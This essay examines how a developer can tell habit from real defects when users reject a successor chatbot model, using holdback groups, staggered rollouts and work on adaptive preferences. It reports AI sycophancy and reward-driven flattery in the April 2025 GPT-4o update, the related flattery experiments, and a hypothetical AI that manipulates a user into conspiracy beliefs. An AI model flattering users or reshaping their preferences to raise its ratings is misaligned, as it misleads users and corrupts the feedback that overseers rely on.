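People who are new to a model may already know the subject well. A translator who has never used the incumbent can still notice that an answer has left out a clause of a contract. The developer should therefore match newcomers to established users by expertise as well as by task. If experienced translators who are new to both models also prefer the incumbent's translations, the established users have probably noticed a real weakness in the successor. If the new translators prefer the successor, habit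 and selection become more likely explanations for the established users' preference for the incumbent.

Experts who have never used a chatbot may be hard to find, and their standards may be unusual. Their expertise also can't replace long experience of a model, because some faults appear only after thirty messages and some mannerisms become irritating only after weeks. The developer could let newcomers alternate between the two models daily for a week, starting with one chosen at random, before they vote. They would then have equal practice with each, so their habits shouldn't strongly favour either one, but a week won't reveal everything that a year would.

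When established users can describe what they notice, the developer can tell newcomers what to look for. Suppose established users say that the successor's quotations are often wrong. The developer gives a random half of the newcomers a note that explains how to check quotations in both answers, without saying which model gets them wrong. If those newcomers choose the successor much less often than the others, the established users' lower rating is based at least partly on knowledge that anyone could acquire. If the note makes no difference, the newcomers may not care about quotations or may not have checked them. The note may also make people give quotations more weight than they normally would. The developer can't use this method to test complaints that established users can't put into words, such as a sense that the successor is slightly off.

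## Following ratings over weeks

Blind votes and new-user comparisons record opinions at one moment, but a developer can also learn from how opinions change after a release. If established users dislike the successor only because it is unfamiliar, their ratings should recover as they use it, whereas a defect should keep their ratings low. However, ratings can also recover when the model has a defect, because unhappy users leave or learn to work around it.

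No published study seems to have followed users through a change of chatbot model while a random group kept the old one. The methods come from experiments on websites, apps and online adverts, so the evidence that they would work for chatbots is indirect.

### How novelty, habit and defects look over time

When a website changes, a novelty effect makes the change look better than it is and a primacy effect makes it look worse, but both fade as people get used to the change. Product designers call the dislike that comes from disrupted habits *change aversion*. The table shows how many percentage points the successor's satisfaction rate would be above or below the incumbent's in each case.

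| Cause (invented figures) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +6 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Disrupted habits | −6 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Lasting defect | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Disrupted habits and a lasting defect | −12 | −9 | −7 | −6 |

In week 1, disrupted habits and a lasting defect produce the same shortfall in ratings, so early ratings don't show which is responsible. Ratings also may not improve steadily after that. Study Bot, for example, generally compared worst with people's own companions in the second week, possibly because the novelty had worn off before people got used to it. A shortfall that never shrinks doesn't prove there is a defect either, because some users may miss the old model's persona for months.

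Usage figures are a poor substitute for ratings, because people may use a product more when it works badly. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* points out that worse search results make people search more in the short term. Sadeghi and colleagues mention a bug that greatly increased page views by showing people a blank page, which they kept refreshing.

Spool (2012), in *Google’s Take on “Change Aversion” Misses the Point*, argues that people love change, and gives the example of a teenage girl getting her first mobile phone. Sedley and Müller (2013), in *Minimizing Change Aversion for the Google Drive Launch*, exclude such cases from change aversion because someone who gets a product for the first time has little to lose. Spool's objection is still a useful warning against blaming every fall in ratings on habit. Google's Aaron Sedley makes a similar point in *Change aversion*.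 He writes that change aversion is no excuse for making a product worse, and that satisfaction will settle below its old level if a company does so.

### Keeping some users on the old model

To see these patterns, a developer has to know how ratings would have changed without the release. Ratings from before the launch aren't enough, because outages, holidays and rival products also affect satisfaction, and users may become pickier over time. The usual solution is a *holdback group*, a random sample of established users who keep the old model while others get the new one.

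People should stay in the same group throughout. In an experiment described in Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), people in the test group on day 1 were still in it on day 78, so Google could measure the effect of prolonged exposure.

Suppose that, in the invented release, 1,000 established users keep the old model and another 1,000 get the new one. Each week the developer asks everyone still using the chatbot whether they are satisfied with its answers.

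| Week (invented figures) | Satisfied with the incumbent | Satisfied with the successor | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | −12 |
| 2 | 70% | 62% | −8 |
| 4 | 69% | 66% | −3 |
| 8 | 68% | 70% | +2 |

Satisfaction with the successor rose by 12 points, while satisfaction with the incumbent fell by 2. This pattern looks like change aversion that faded. The two groups seem about equally satisfied by the end. The final difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it doesn't show that the successor is ahead.

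Even a smooth launch is hard to explain without a holdback group. Sedley and Müller report that users showed no aversion when Google replaced its Docs file list with Google Drive in 2012. Google had planned to prepare users for the change, explain its benefits and let them switch between the old and new versions. It also surveyed random samples of users about their satisfaction. But the paper compares the launch with other redesigns, not with a group that kept the old file list, so users may have been content simply because Drive was better.

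Keeping a holdback group on a chatbot's old model has drawbacks besides the cost of running it. People in the group may read about the new model and resent not having it, or they may use the new model at work and the old one at home.

### Measuring what users have learned

To separate the initial effect of a change from what users learn afterwards, Sadeghi and colleagues write the average result in week t as

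average = α + βₜ for users of the old version

average = α + βₜ + τ + δₜ for users of the new version

Here α is the starting level, βₜ covers everything that affects both groups in week t, and τ is the effect of the new version in week 1. The last term, δₜ, is how much that effect has changed since week 1, so it starts at zero. If T is the average for the new version and C the average for the old one, then

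δₜ = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁)

The first bracket removes α and τ, leaving δₜ plus any change that affected both groups. Subtracting the second bracket removes that shared change. In the invented release, δ₈ = (70 − 58) − (68 − 70) = 14 points. Adding this to the initial effect of −12 gives the final difference of +2.

This estimator needs only two groups, but it counts any change in the effect as learning. If engineers fix a fault in the new model in week 3, the resulting rise in satisfaction will look like users getting used to the model.

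A Microsoft app experiment illustrates the problem. When people first opened the app after an update, one group saw a special page about the changes and the other saw the regular page, with about 300,000 users in each group. In the first three days, the group with the special page viewed the regular page 5.07% less often. By week 3 the difference was 1.23% and no longer statistically significant. Sadeghi and colleagues interpret the early change as user learning. However, the special page replaced the regular one only once, so the percentage difference would have shrunk as people kept opening the app, even if nobody had learned anything.

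Chen and colleagues recommend measuring novelty with a *staggered rollout*, which avoids part of this problem. Suppose another group keeps the old model for seven weeks and switches to the new one in week 8. In that week, 56% of this group are satisfied with the new model, compared with 70% of the people who have used it since week 1. The difference is again 14 points, but both groups are using the same version in the same week. A fault that engineers repaired in week 3 can affect this estimate only if the experienced users still remember it.

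To measure learning every week, the developer needs a new group each week, so each group is small. If n users are divided equally among k groups, the variance of the staggered estimate is 2kσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one user's weekly result. The variance of the two-group estimate is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between the same user's results in two different weeks. Eight weekly measurements require nine groups, and if ρ is 0.5, the staggered design then needs 4.5 times as many users as the two-group design for the same precision. Three groups are enough if the developer only wants to know how much users have learned by the end, and they require 1.5 times as many users.

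### Google's common test period

Hohnhold and colleagues showed every group the same adverts before each experiment, to check that the groups behaved alike from the start, and again in the post-period at the end. A developer who relies on the post-period gets no results until the experiment ends, which can take months.

To get results sooner, the Google team added a comparison group, chosen afresh each day from people who otherwise saw the usual adverts. That day, this group saw the same new adverts as the long-term group, but only the long-term group was used to them. The team followed ten changes to the number or ranking of adverts this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve.

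Better adverts made people more willing to click, and worse ones made them less willing. The effect was strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. According to the team, this benefited both users and the business, even though a short test might have favoured showing more adverts. A short test could likewise favour a new AI model whose flattering answers win votes in the first week but irritate people by the tenth.

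### Why daily averages mislead

People don't all start using a successor on the same day. Chen and colleagues point out that on any day after the launch, some users are seeing a change for the first time while others have seen it many times. Researchers therefore can't work out the size of a novelty effect from daily averages alone.

Suppose 55% of people are satisfied after their first session with the successor, and 70% after their fifth and every later session. On launch day everyone is new to it, so the average is 55%. A week later, if 20% of that day's users are new to it and 80% have had at least five sessions, the average is 67%. If many occasional users then return from a holiday, so that 60% of the day's users are new to the successor, the average falls to 61%. The developer might suspect a fault, although new and experienced users are each as satisfied as before.

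The developer can instead group ratings by how many sessions each person has had with the new model. But the keenest users build up sessions fastest, so the groups would differ in keenness as well as experience. A staggered rollout is better if start dates are assigned at random, because how long people have had to gain experience then doesn't depend on how keen they are.

Averages over the whole period since launch can also be misleading. In a LinkedIn example, a notification recommending a contact might double the invitations people send that day but hardly affect other days. As days without a notification accumulate, the average effect falls, even though each notification works as well as the first. A developer would see the same pattern if it offered a new model only for programming but measured overall satisfaction with the chatbot.

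LinkedIn's software checks for novelty by fitting a curve to the first week's daily effects. It raises an alert only if the curve fits well and moves in one direction, and the largest daily effect differs significantly from the smallest. Even then, the cause may not be novelty. If an experiment starts at a weekend, its results may drift because people behave differently on weekdays, so developers should compare whole weeks.

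### When unhappy users leave

The weekly percentages in the invented release covered only people who were still using the chatbot. The table adds the number of people still using it, and its last column compares satisfied users as a percentage of the original 1,000 in each group.

| Week (invented figures) | Incumbent: still active | Incumbent: satisfied | Successor: still active | Successor: satisfied | Difference among everyone assigned |
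|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 | 580 | −12.0 |
| 2 | 990 | 693 | 950 | 589 | −10.4 |
| 4 | 980 | 676 | 900 | 594 | −8.2 |
| 8 | 960 | 653 | 860 | 602 | −5.1 |

By week 8, 140 people had left the successor group and 40 had left the incumbent group. The number of people satisfied with the successor rose by 22, but the percentage rose by 12 points because fewer people remained in the group. Among everyone assigned, the successor is 5.1 points behind, with a margin of error of about 4.2 points. This comparison counts the people in each group who are still there and satisfied, so the developer doesn't have to guess what those who left thought.

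To find out how many people changed their minds, the developer has to compare the same people's answers in both weeks. Suppose that 572 of the 860 people who stayed (66.5%) were already satisfied with the successor in week 1. Then only 3.5 points of the 12-point rise came from people changing their minds, and the other 8.5 points are a false recovery caused by people leaving.

Users who leave also distort the estimate of learning. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend counting absent users as zero for measures where that makes sense, such as clicks, and otherwise assuming that similar kinds of users are missing from both groups. That assumption is doubtful in the invented release, where far more people left one group than the other. If the developer counts everyone assigned to each group, the estimate of learning falls from 14 points to about 7, most of which comes from the decline in the incumbent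 group.

People can also keep using the chatbot but stop answering surveys. Sedley and Müller call for research into whether this makes surveys less representative after a launch. A developer can compare response rates in the two groups and, if they differ, try harder to reach people who have stopped answering.

### When users adapt to a worse model

Even if nobody leaves, a recovery in ratings doesn't prove that the successor is as good as the incumbent. Suppose the successor drops the last rows of long tables. After a few weeks, users may learn to split their tables in two and become satisfied again, but the defect is still there and they spend extra time on every long table. The developer should therefore rerun the defect checks even after ratings have recovered.

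People's tastes may also adapt. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings of cold versions of a model rose over the month, although the versions didn't change. If ratings of an unfamiliar style tend to rise with use, they could recover for a somewhat worse successor just as they would for a better one.

The developer can measure how much tastes have changed by giving both groups the same blind comparison after eight weeks. Suppose 46% of the holdback group choose the successor's answers, compared with 54% of the people who have been using it. The 8-point difference suggests that using the successor made people like it more, provided the developer also collects votes from those who left. But each group prefers the model it has been using, so neither result shows which model is better. Newcomers' votes are better evidence of that.

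A developer could also return a random half of willing users to their old model. If their satisfaction falls and then recovers, this suggests that changing models is disruptive in either direction. If it rises immediately and stays high, the new model probably suited them less well. However, this test disrupts people's habits twice.

### The softer reception of GPT-5.1

Reddit users received GPT-5.1 in November 2025 more favourably than GPT-5 in August, which may mean that people had got used to the change. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe this as a partial recovery that came more from the backlash dying down than from enthusiasm. Complaints about removed features, for example, became less common, but several narrower complaints increased.

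But by November, OpenAI had changed the model and given paying users GPT-4o back, and some of the angriest users may have cancelled or lost interest. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the same users came to like the same model more.

OpenAI could have separated some of these causes by keeping a random group of users on an unchanged version of GPT-5 while others moved to GPT-5.1. If the GPT-5 group had become more satisfied, even counting the users who left, that would have suggested that people were getting used to the model. If only the GPT-5.1 group had become more satisfied, the new model would have been the more likely explanation.

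### How long to wait

Experiments with online adverts suggest that people can take months to adapt. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) compared people who always saw more or fewer adverts with people who only occasionally did. After three months, most of the long-term effects had not levelled off, although they were much smaller than the immediate effects.

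How long people took to adapt also depended on how often they visited. Daily users adapted quickly, and their response to the adverts then stayed fairly flat, while people who had not visited in the previous month took much longer to reach a similar response. A chatbot developer should therefore look at daily and occasional users separately. Four weeks seems a reasonable minimum for daily users, and eight to twelve weeks is safer if many people use the chatbot only occasionally. These are rough guesses, because getting used to a model's answers may take more or less time than learning to ignore adverts.

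Fitting a curve to early results can shorten the wait, but it is risky. Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a 14-day experiment with an effect that faded at a rate of 0.333 a day. The two-group method estimated the rate well, at 0.339 with a standard error of 0.052. The staggered design gave 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107, which is almost useless for prediction. The simulation favored both methods because its effect followed an exponential curve, which a chatbot's ratings may not.

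The developer should choose the end date and the number of users before the release. Someone who checks the results every week and stops at the first significant difference will too often mistake chance for a real effect. By the end date, the difference should have been roughly stable for several weeks or be changing too slowly to affect the decision.

A serious defect that engineers can reproduce, such as lost data or dangerous advice, justifies stopping the test early. So does an unusually high number of departures, because those users may not come back and the remaining ratings become harder to interpret. High early ratings don't justify ending the holdback, since they may come from novelty. The website experiments suggest that a steep early fall is unlikely to turn into a gain but can still shrink to nothing. The developer should look for a defect immediately and, if the checks find none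 and few people are leaving, let the test continue.

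## Whether preferences formed by the old model should count

A developer may know exactly how much of a low rating comes from an acquired taste and still not know whether to count it. In the invented release, six weeks with the incumbent lowered the successor's share of blind votes by 4 percentage points. The users who account for those 4 points really do prefer the incumbent's answers now, so a developer that ignores their taste gives them answers they like less. But counting that taste in full gives the incumbent extra votes just because users had it first.

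Philosophers have debated for decades whether such preferences should count, and AI researchers have begun to ask the same about preferences that an AI system can change. Their examples involve foxes, poverty and conspiracy theories, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a change of chatbot.

### Sour grapes and low expectations

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe people who stop wanting what they can't have, and he argued that this undermines their autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees but thinks Elster didn't fully explain why. Colburn argues that these preferences come from covert influence, a cause the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour if it knew it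 believed this only because they were out of reach. Colburn contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately change their desires, as when someone who loses a job sets out to enjoy cheaper hobbies.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little. A government that judged their welfare by how satisfied they felt would then conclude that they needed little help. Sen and Nussbaum therefore prefer to ask what people are able to do, such as eat well, go to school or take part in politics.

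Even so, few commentators would disregard adaptive preferences altogether, according to *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010). In *In defense of adaptive preferences*, Bruckner (2009) argues that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the rest. For example, someone who loves mountains because they grew up far from the sea may know that this is the reason and still be glad of the preference.

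A taste for a familiar chatbot resembles these cases in some ways. The models available to the user shaped it, probably without the user noticing. Some users also learn to expect too little. If a model always dropped the last rows of long tables, some users will have stopped asking for long tables, and they may see no benefit in a successor that gets them right. Sen's and Nussbaum's worry applies here, because the developer would be wrong to conclude that these users have no use for long tables.

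In other ways, GPT-4o's defenders bear little resemblance to the fox. They kept praising the model after OpenAI removed it, whereas the fox disparages the grapes it can't have. Many users also had alternatives, since most respondents in Awan and colleagues' survey used more than one AI platform. And liking long, warm answers is not a sign of deprivation, except perhaps in someone who has nobody else to talk to.

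The fable of the fox and the grapes fits users better after the old model is replaced than before. Once it is gone, they have only the successor, and they may come to like it partly for that reason. If ratings rise in the weeks after a release, as developers hope, the rise can also reflect an adaptive preference. A developer who discounts users' preference for the old model because exposure produced it should, to be consistent, also discount their later preference for the new one.

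### Three ways to treat an acquired taste

One view is that the developer should count what people want now, even if the old model shaped it. A novelist who has drafted two books with a model knows better than any engineer whether the successor's drafts are usable, and a widower who talks to a model in the evenings knows what those conversations do for him. All tastes are shaped by experience, and nobody tells people who grew up on spicy food that their liking for it shouldn't count when they choose a restaurant. A company that decides which of its customers' wishes are genuine will also be tempted to dismiss those that are expensive to satisfy. GPT-4o's users relied on a similar idea when they demanded to choose their own model.

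Present preferences depend on which model came first. Eight weeks into the hypothetical release, most people in each group preferred the model they had been using. Counting those preferences means keeping each group on its current model, even though the groups were assigned by chance. That is sensible if a company can run both models indefinitely, but it doesn't help a company that has to choose one.

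A developer could instead discount tastes that its own product created. Otherwise it could release a model that flatters people, wait until they are used to it, and cite their votes as proof that they want more flattery. In the invented release, discounting would mean adding back the 4 points, which raises the successor's 46% among established users to 50%. But people also learn from using a product. A programmer may have come to value short, testable functions because a model kept writing them. The product created this taste too, but it is probably an improvement. An experiment that measures habituation by counting votes can't distinguish this kind of learning from mere familiarity.

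Bruckner's emphasis on people's own appraisal suggests asking users to judge once they know enough. The developer could let people work with each model for several weeks, in random order. It would then explain how the two differ, mention that long use can make a style more appealing, and ask which model they would want to be used to in a year. Some users will say they like long answers only because they are used to them, but want them anyway. Colburn's objection is much weaker in their case, because they know what influenced them. Others may decide they had simply got used to padding.

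This approach lets users decide without the order of the releases determining the result. But it is expensive, and users form new habits during a month with each model. A model can also influence their appraisal, since someone whose model has constantly agreed with them for a year may sincerely endorse that behavior.

### Preferences that an AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. AI researchers often model a task as a series of steps, each earning a reward, and look for the behaviour that earns the highest total. These models usually assume that a person's standards for judging each step never change. Carroll and colleagues let the standards depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter.

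In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he sees them he will become a believer and want more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximises this total will convert Bob if it has at least three steps. No behaviour is best by both the original and the converted Bob's standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

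Most people would side with the original Bob. But if the AI instead nagged someone into taking up running, which he hated at first and then loved, many would side with his later self, even though the numbers could be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable. The mathematics alone may therefore not determine whether the earlier or later preferences should count, and choosing between them is a value judgement.

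They compare eight possible objectives. The table shows five of them, each with its closest equivalent in chatbot tests. r(t, θ) is how good step t seems to a person in state of mind θ. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step t and ends in state θ_H. Without the AI, they would have been in state θ′ₜ at step t. θ* is a state that somebody has chosen as correct.

| Whose standards apply | Total to maximise | Closest chatbot measure | Main problem |
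|---|---|---|---|
| The person's at the start | Σ r(t, θ₀) | Newcomers' votes | Holds people to views they may have good reason to change |
| The person's at each moment | Σ r(t, θₜ) | Weekly satisfaction ratings | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Σ r(t, θ_H) | A survey after months of use | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Σ r(t, θ′ₜ) | Votes from a waiting list | Gives no credit for improving anyone's standards |
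| One set chosen as correct | Σ r(t, θ*) | Choices after informed use of both models | Somebody has to choose the set |

The other three objectives are more cautious. One looks only one step ahead, and another forbids the AI from changing how the person's standards would otherwise have developed. The last allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

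Going by people's original preferences doesn't even guarantee that the AI will leave them alone. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into a life he then hates. Similarly, if a developer relies on newcomers' votes, the newcomers may choose a style they will later regret.

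The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of which wishes count. A developer may also find a policy that most users consider acceptable, even if no policy is provably the best.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Flattery is a hard test for all three positions because people can enjoy it immediately and object to it later. OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o that it released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, a score the model learns to raise during training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

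OpenAI released the update because it did well in A/B tests, although some expert testers had doubts. No evaluation in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

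Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the New York Times, says the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also says that the version had won the A/B test because users came back more often, and that management put engagement first. If that is right, OpenAI had better evidence against the release than its own account suggests.

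The A/B test recorded what people wanted at the time, and it supported the wrong decision. Discounting acquired tastes would not have helped, because the users in the test apparently liked the new version before they had time to get used to it. Telling them that the model agreed with people too much, and then asking whether they wanted it, might have exposed the problem. It isn't certain that anyone changed their mind, though, because the people who complained in public may not have been those who liked the model in the test. OpenAI has published no figures that would settle this.

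After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this would only partly solve the problem. They give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes people distrust later recommendations, so a system that looks further ahead will avoid it. But looking further ahead also gives a system more reason to change people. An AI that plans three steps ahead benefits from converting Bob, but one that plans only one or two steps ahead does not. If months of flattery make people want flattery, their long-term satisfaction with a flattering model will also be high.

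OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. This gives expert testers more power to overrule users. It would have prevented the April mistake, but it could also lead the company to reject a model because it conflicts with the testers' own acquired tastes.

### How much flattery people choose

Two experiments from 2026 tested people's demand for flattery without telling them which version of a chatbot they were using. Their results appear to conflict. Both are indirect evidence about familiarity bias, because neither compared people who were used to different models.

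In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then discussed most of the decisions with a chatbot for up to four minutes each. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and whether it had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. That instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments supporting the person's leaning from 62% to 77%.

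Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less than the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although this last difference was only marginally significant. The effects are tiny, and because the ordinary version was already sycophantic, they are evidence only that people did not want additional flattery. As Conlon and Schwardmann note, they are not evidence that people dislike flattery as such.

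In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, most people chose the sycophantic chatbot. The researchers asked 500 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and discuss it briefly with three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. All three ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic one affirmed the person's views, another stayed impartial and the third questioned the person's reasoning. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

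The two studies offered people different alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that challenged people and a neutral one. The neutral chatbot's answers had passed through a second step that removed any remaining validation, which made it more reserved than most commercial chatbots. People may want some affirmation but no more than current chatbots give them. They may also want more of it when they discuss a personal problem than when they decide how to invest.

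People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say they chose as they did because the chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Someone who counts present preferences could argue that feeling understood is a real benefit and people are entitled to want it. But each conversation lasted only three turns, so the choice has the same weakness as the A/B test that misled OpenAI.

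There is also evidence that flattery harms users in ways they may not notice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer than people who had no chat. The more sycophantic version reduced errors by less, though the difference between the versions was not always significant. It also made people more certain of their answers. Users know their own work and relationships, but they can't correct for a mistake that the model has made them more confident about.

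It is less clear whether flattery makes people want more of it. In another part of the same project, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. People's sense that the chatbot understood them grew faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic version also ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

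These results give some support to discounting preferences that a product creates, since the flattering chatbot seems to have changed how people judged the alternatives to it. But the effects were small, and the alternatives were friends and family rather than another model. The researchers did not let participants choose between the three styles after the three weeks, so the results don't show whether people who had got used to flattery wanted it more than people who had not.

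Of the three positions, informed endorsement seems to handle flattery best, because it can account for drawbacks that users don't notice unless told. The developer could show users where a model agreed with their mistakes, then ask again which model they prefer. If they still choose the flattering one for a chat about a bad day, that preference deserves weight, but it doesn't follow that the model should also agree with them about a drug dose or a tax return.

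### Whether GPT-4o's users only missed flattery

Some people infer from the sycophancy problem that users were attached to GPT-4o only because they liked flattery, and that OpenAI could safely ignore that attachment. The best evidence for this is that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, flattered people less. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5 cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%, which fits the ratings in Surge AI's blind comparison.

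Users who lost GPT-4o lost more than its sycophancy. The same evaluators also found it less robotic and more emotionally intelligent, and neither quality requires a model to agree with everything. According to VentureBeat's figures, more than 85% of GPT-4o's responses were not sycophantic. The April episode also does not fit easily with the inference that users missed the sycophancy. There was a backlash when OpenAI made GPT-4o much more flattering, and the model people fought to keep four months later was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn for excessive flattery.

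The protesters also gave broader reasons. Wu found that only 10.7% of the #keep4o posts that cited the model's style or the quality of its responses gave no other kind of reason, while 42% also cited trust or the continuity of a relationship. Of the posts that cited personal support or a history of working together, 63% also mentioned trust or continuity. A user who has spent a year developing a way of working with a model can lose something valuable even if the model never flattered them.

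Stated reasons can't rule out flattery, however. Few people would write that they miss being flattered, and they would more likely say that the model understood them. Many of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants gave that reason for choosing the sycophantic chatbot. Some people who posted about trust and understanding may therefore have been describing flattery without realising it.

A developer could test the inference by varying warmth and flattery separately across four versions of the successor. People attached to the old model would try each version without knowing how they differ, and say whether they would accept it as a replacement.

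| Share who would accept it (invented figures) | Agrees only when the user is right | Agrees too readily |
|---|---|---|
| Cool tone | 30% | 33% |
| Warm tone | 55% | 57% |

In this example, a warm tone raises acceptance by about 25 points, and flattery raises it by only 2 or 3. These people would mostly have missed the warmth, which the developer could restore without making the model less honest. If flattery had made the larger difference, the inference would be closer to the truth.

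The developer would need to check the four versions before the test. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research finding that training models to be warm could also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, so a version meant to be warm and honest may still flatter people. The test also leaves out anything a new model can't reproduce in a short trial, such as a shared history. Someone who rejects all four versions may be attached to that history rather than to flattery.

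## From test results to a release decision

In the invented release, 39% of established users chose the successor when they could see the models' names. With the results of the other tests, the accounting formula breaks that figure down as

50 + 2 − 2 − 4 − 7 = 39

The successor gains 2 percentage points from its advantage among people who have never used the incumbent (Q). It loses 2 to selection, 4 to habituation and 7 to the label effect. Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others.

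| Invented figures | Estimate | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage among people without history (Q) | 2 | 3.4 | −1.4 to 5.4 |
| Selection (S) | 2 | 3.7 | −1.7 to 5.7 |
| Habituation (H) | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| Label effect (L) | 7 | 2.2 | 4.8 to 9.2 |
| Established users choosing the successor, names shown | 39% | 3.0 | 36% to 42% |

The 39% was measured directly in a vote, so it would hold even if the breakdown were wrong. The label effect is the most reliable of the four terms, because the developer assigned users to groups at random and included a group with swapped names. The estimate may still be too low, because some users in the blind group recognised the incumbent's style. If the true label effect is 10 points, habituation and selection together account for 3 points instead of 6. Of the other three terms, only habituation is clearly distinguishable from zero.

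The successor's 52% share among new users is too close to an even split to call a clear win. With 1,000 of these users, the true share could be anywhere from 48.6% to 55.4%. The people who started the six-week experiment without the incumbent also chose the successor 52% of the time. There were 2,450 of them, which narrows the range to between about 50% and 54%, but the lower end is still a tie.

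The 52% also depends on the mix of tasks. New users chose the successor 60% of the time for work and 40% of the time for personal talk. If personal talk made up half of all tasks instead of 40%, the lead would disappear. These voters were not accustomed to the old model, so the successor seems to be better at work and worse at personal talk. Established users who complain about their personal conversations are at least partly right about the successor, even if habit makes them dislike it more.

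The votes alone give the developer little reason to replace the incumbent, so the case for replacing it has to rest mainly on other advantages, such as the successor being safer, cheaper to run or much better at programming. If the successor has such an advantage, the 39% is a poor reason to abandon it, since more than half of the 13-point drop from 52% comes from the names. But in the eight-week trial, 14% of the people moved to the successor left, compared with 4% of those who kept the incumbent. A sensible decision would be to give new customers the successor for work and let established users keep the incumbent for a stated period while engineers improve the successor's handling of personal conversations.

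### Matching the response to the pattern

The table lists the patterns a developer is most likely to find and possible responses to each. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing these responses after a change of chatbot, so the evidence that they work is indirect.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Worse for everyone, in every test | Genuine regression | Fix the successor before release, or revert if it is already out |
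| Worse only with old prompts | Prompts that suit the incumbent | Help users migrate their prompts |
| Worse only when the names are showing | Label effect | Change the announcement |
| Worse only for established users, even in a blind comparison | Habituation, selection, or faults that newcomers miss | Offer a style setting and keep the incumbent for a stated period |
| Worse for one kind of task | A regression that the average hides | Fix that task, and leave it on the incumbent until then |
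| Worse at first, then level | Disrupted habits, or unhappy users leaving | Keep the incumbent for a stated period and count departures |

A release can fit several rows at once. The invented release gets fewer votes when users can see the model names, loses more blind comparisons among established users, and is worse for personal conversations. A developer who responded only to the largest effect would rewrite the announcement and leave the other problems unfixed.

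Reverting disrupts users least when the change is recent. In June 2025 OpenAI updated its reasoning model o4-mini to improve the length of its answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rolled the update back less than a week later, after automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. Few users could have got used to the new version by then. After three months, going back would make everyone who had adapted switch again, and newcomers would have to adjust to a model they had never used.

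Changing the announcement means giving people accurate expectations, since hiding the model's name would only postpone their reaction. OpenAI did not announce its sycophantic GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to explain the known limitations of even incremental updates. For the hypothetical successor, an honest announcement would say that it is better at work tasks and that some people will find its conversation less warm. This should reduce the label effect if it comes from disappointed expectations, but will probably make little difference if it comes from attachment to the current model's name.

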